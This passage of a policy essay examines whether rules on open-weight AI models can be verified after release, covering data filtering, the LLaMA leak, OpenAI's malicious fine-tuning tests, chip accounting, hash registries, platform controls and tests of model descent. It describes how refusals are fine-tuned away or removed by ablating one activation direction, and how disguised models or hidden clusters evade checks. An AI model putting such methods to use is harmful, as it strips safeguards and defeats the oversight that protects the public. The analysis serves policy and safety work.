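If the records are sound, the developer can publish the weights and would not need to track every copy on account of that subject. It would still have to guard any unfiltered version it made for trusted customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid making such a version by keeping a filtered model on its own computers and giving approved users a database of the missing material, which the model would read in the prompt.

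As with other selective protection, the parties have to name the subjects in advance, but with filtering, a danger they discover later may require pretraining the model again. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether a developer can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them, since the two overlap so much.

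*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that whoever chooses the subjects to remove could use the same filters on historical events or political viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset also affects other developers' models. An agreement could require developers to publish the list of removed subjects, though perhaps not the search terms, and let the Verifier confirm that they removed little else.

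The largest gap in a ban on adding a named ability is that somebody else can supply the missing data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is right that a user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned, but a user can still teach it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access either to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because their models mostly needed data on a particular family of viruses to become good at tasks involving that family and did not pick up the skill from other families. Withholding data might therefore work for unpublished experiments on a new pathogen. It is much less promising for papers already in university libraries, or for anything an unfiltered open-weight model can write out on request.

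## Open-weight models and what can be regulated after release

Confining a model's copies and building resistance into its weights both have to start before anyone publishes the weights. Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little time there may be. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers as ordinary, readable files. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people shared them over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but it could not reach the copies on people's own drives. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned it to follow instructions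 for less than $600.

Meta had chosen who received the weights but could not control what the recipients did with them. In July 2023 it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and many other developers have since published weights deliberately. These models are a good test of the Oxford argument because nobody can now control their copies. If governments can still verify compliance with useful rules about them, control is less necessary than Harack and colleagues suggest.

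### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among them for cyber capabilities. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged both models capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

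Epoch AI found that, on its broad index of ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen.

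The gap also widens on long tasks. The US standards agency NIST had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the older GLM-5.2 reached step 11. According to Import AI (2026), AISI used the same test and found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

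These lags between closed and open-weight models limit how long a government benefits from controlling a closed model. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and the lag is six months, anyone can download a model with a similar ability in July. The government has until then to prepare, or longer if developers decide not to publish such a model.

### Why nobody can recall a release

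Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules. Several parties in different countries may have modified a harmful model in turn, so it can be hard to establish who is responsible.

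The size of the newest models is only a modest obstacle. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, has 975 billion weights. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), a compressed version runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory. The draft treaty described earlier would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. Fine-tuning can also take little compute, because Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token. Training it on 10 million tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the $6 run on the 70-billion-weight model took, although large models of this kind are harder to train efficiently.

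### Testing the worst modification before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to modify the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 150,000 times the cost of the $6 run.

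They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as good at general science questions. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it specialist material and a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

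Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. In their main biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

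The fine-tuned version was generally slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored an average of 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

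OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge by filtering its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect. The closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, did about equally well on biology questions after OpenAI removed its refusals in the same way.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can compare the model's scores with o3's, but they therefore cannot check whether the thresholds were sensible. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider modifiers with more resources,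 such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes its own version.

This is still much better evidence than a test of whether the published model refuses bad requests. But it covers only the training methods and data OpenAI had in 2025, and people will be able to try newer ones on gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. Comparing each release with existing open-weight models can also hide how small increases in danger add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, even though the total rises by 30 points.

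### Whether other developers run such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, using download figures from that October. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

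The finding no longer describes all open-weight developers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. The modified models gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. The company describes training only to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to become better at dangerous tasks.

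Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not among the most capable models, and by the company's own figures it scores below GLM-5.2 on most tests. Inkling is therefore not really a counterexample to a claim about frontier models, and it is not evidence of how Z.ai or Moonshot test their models. A government could require every developer in its jurisdiction to run such a test before publishing a model, and a Verifier could check the results while the developer still held the only copies.

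### Accounting for the use of chips

After publication, a Verifier can still ask what people do with large collections of chips. Baker and colleagues would have organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips declare, in confidence, which clusters they have and what each one does. The Verifier then has to check four things:

- The chips performed the computations that the organisation declared.
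- The models, data and code in those computations obey the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

Baker and colleagues chose to count chips because other inputs are harder to trace. Electricity has too many uses, and data and algorithms take up little physical space. They describe six mostly independent ways to carry out the checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

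A sensible violator will choose the route covered by the weakest check. If the Verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the violator will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system will have about a 30 per cent chance of catching the violation.

This kind of accounting works equally well for open-weight and closed models. If a company declares that it spent a week fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on 2,000 chips, the Verifier can repeat a sample of the training and test the result without knowing who else has GLM-5.3. The method fails for small runs on undeclared machines. Baker and colleagues exclude these runs, partly to avoid intruding on people's own computers.

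### Registries and fingerprint checks

A registry would give the Verifier a list of known models. Each entry could record the hash of the weights, who made them, which model they came from and the results of any required tests. A registry by itself covers only people who register, but governed hardware could enforce registration.

The enforcement would rely on secure boot, a feature that makes a chip start only with approved system software. Chip makers normally decide what to approve, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to a Verifier. The process might then work like this:

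1. A company registers a model, and the Verifier signs an updated list of permitted hashes.
2. When a governed chip loads the model, the approved software hashes the weights and any adapter.
3. If the hashes are on the list, the model runs. Otherwise the software refuses to run it, or runs it and keeps a signed record for the Verifier.

Hashing a model takes little time. The compressed version of Inkling is about 500 gigabytes, which one processor core could hash in about four minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. Using several cores could make this faster, and the computer needs to hash the model only when loading it.

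The list has to name permitted models rather than banned ones, because even slight fine-tuning would give a banned model a new hash and let it pass. Under a permitted list, the chip would reject the modified model as unknown, but it would also reject a hospital's harmless modification until somebody registered it. A model under online learning would need a new entry for every update. The Verifier could reduce this work by automatically registering models that governed chips had fine-tuned under an audit.

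A harder problem is that a chip cannot easily distinguish a model from other data. It multiplies large tables of numbers, and a user could label the weights as weather data. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to approve every program as well as every model. That might suit a data centre that runs a few commercial services, but researchers who write new code every day would find it intolerable. Keeping a record and inspecting samples later would interfere less, but the forbidden model might already have run. Casper and colleagues also doubt that locking models to approved hardware would be practical while open-weight models change so quickly, and expect the specialised equipment to be too expensive for some developers.

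### Controls that a platform keeps

A company that runs models for customers can impose limits that don't depend on the weights. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run. Commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but it is often not secure enough for a regulator to rely on. None of the 20 was rated adequate against a powerful state that runs the models itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, but a second rater gave the same score to five of the seven methods they checked.

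According to the paper, fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model, but controls on the platform that runs it can remain. Suppose a customer trains an open-weight model to answer every question about poisons, then uploads it to a cloud service. The service can still filter the questions and answers, limit the number of requests, check the customer's identity and close the account. The customer cannot remove these controls by fine-tuning because the service runs them separately from the model.

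How much the platform can see depends on what it sells. A company that hosts a model can read the requests, but reading every request intrudes on users' privacy much more than asking who is paying for a large training run. A company that rents out only chips may know only who paid and how long the chips ran, and confidential computing would hide even more of the customer's work. A customer who objects to any of this monitoring can run the model on their own hardware, which *Beyond Training* treats as a gap in coverage.

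### Testing whether one model descends from another

When investigators find a harmful model, they may want to know which model it came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and a method for reconstructing a family tree of models from their weights alone.

One such test relies on the fact that the small units in a model's layers have no natural order. Swapping unit 12 with unit 57 and adjusting the connections to match leaves the model's answers exactly the same. A fine-tuned copy keeps similar units in the same positions as the original, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, whereas models that began with different random weights would line up this way only by chance. The tester measures how closely the two models match, then shuffles one model's units 999 times and measures again each time. If the models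 are unrelated, the original order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match of all 1,000.

The tester can therefore choose the rate of false matches, but anyone checking a large site needs a very low rate. Casper and colleagues expect sites to receive thousands of new models a day. If a site compared 2,000 uploads a day with 100 well-known models, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 200 false matches daily. A rate of 1 in a million would produce about one every five days.

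The rate of missed matches is much harder to state, because it depends on how hard the modifier tries to disguise the model. Shuffling the units takes almost no effort and defeats the simple test, so the tester would first have to work out which units correspond. Casper and colleagues list deliberate disguise and models made by averaging several others among the unsolved problems. Watermarks, which developers hide in a model to identify it later, can also become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or rounding.

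Distillation makes it harder to define a modified model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A comparison of Inkling's weights with Kimi's would probably show no relation. A rule on modified models would therefore have to specify whether a model trained on another's outputs counts as its descendant. Even a perfect test of descent could only be used on models that someone had already found.

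### The American debate of 2026

The first US export controls on AI models themselves, imposed in June 2026, applied to closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

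The order took effect quickly because one company controlled access to the models. Tech Policy Press explains that open-weight models had escaped export controls because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce their risks, but only at the right chokepoints, the few places where a government can block an activity. The most obvious chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the model. After publication, the remaining candidates are chip suppliers and cloud companies, which can affect large-scale use but not the use of a copy on somebody's own machine.

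Others doubt that export controls achieve much. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. An article in Lawfare points out that China narrowed the gap during three years of tightening chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. These are good reasons not to expect export controls to preserve an American lead, but they matter less to a Verifier, who needs to know where the chips are regardless of who leads.

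Some writers want to ban open-weight models that fail a safety review. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. An article in Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm everyone except criminals. The comparison is partly right, because a ban could keep a dangerous model off major websites and cloud services even if some people ignored the ban. But each illegal gun has to be made and delivered, while everyone who wants a banned model can get it from a single surviving copy.

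An American ban also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Another article in Tech Policy Press cautions that China has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Restrictions by both governments could slow the release of future models, but they would not retrieve GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

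A narrower rule could bar Chinese models only from work that companies do for the US government. An agency could verify much of this by inspecting its contractors' systems. It would need tests of whether one model was derived from another to recognise a Chinese model under a new name, and it would have to decide how to treat an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

Restrictions on publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts treated the source code of encryption software as speech in cases that began in the 1990s. Weights are a less obvious case because people can read source code but cannot usefully read billions of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.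 Courts have generally required quick decisions and prompt judicial review when the government makes people obtain permission to speak. A rule about what a data centre runs would probably raise fewer such problems than a ban on publishing weights.

### The case for open release

Much of what researchers know about tampering comes from models they could download. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. In some models, removing a single direction from the internal activations is enough to stop refusals. Outside testers also needed the weights to show that TAR and similar defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. A company could give vetted researchers the same access privately, but it would then choose who checked its work.

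Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices and let users adapt a model without the developer's permission. A hospital can correct a fault that matters only to its own patients, or keep using a version that works after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Cyber defenders benefit too. The winners of a US government competition in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models, partly so that such tools can spread widely.

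The June shutdown is a good argument for not depending on a few firms. Customers around the world lost access to two of Anthropic's models because of one government's order, while anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers could keep using it. Open weights do not guarantee independence, though. Sharma compares China's approach to Huawei's earlier telecoms strategy, in which the supplier gives something away and then sells the equipment and services that go with it.

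Thinking Machines proposes opening access in stages. Defenders would use a model first, then the public would get monitored access, and customers could fine-tune it on the company's computers before anyone received the weights. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it. It sells fine-tuning as a service, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage, but the reasoning is sound. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but it cannot undo a release. Waiting also leaves researchers, small firms and defenders without the model in the meantime. For a model little more capable than those already available, the benefits of releasing it sooner probably outweigh the small added risk. Those benefits are a weaker argument for releasing the first open-weight model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

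### What a Verifier could establish

Suppose the United States and China agreed in December 2026 that nobody may fine-tune GLM-5.3 to attack power stations. With enough investment, a Verifier could learn to account for large clusters, check which models governed chips load, and test the modified versions companies declare. Platforms could filter requests and report suspicious customers. Together these measures could show that the largest companies and data centres were obeying the rule. That would be valuable because an attacker needs many chips to run thousands of copies of the model at once.

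None of this would rule out that someone had modified a copy elsewhere. One person with eight rented or unregistered chips could break the rule, and the Verifier might learn of it only after an attack. The Oxford argument therefore holds for a ban that covers every copy, but a rule about conduct on governed machines does not require control of the model.

Baker and colleagues expect violations of any fixed limit to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, so they think verification should focus on the newest abilities and give people time to build defences before those abilities spread. That time has already passed for GLM-5.3, so the two governments would do more good by securing the power stations.
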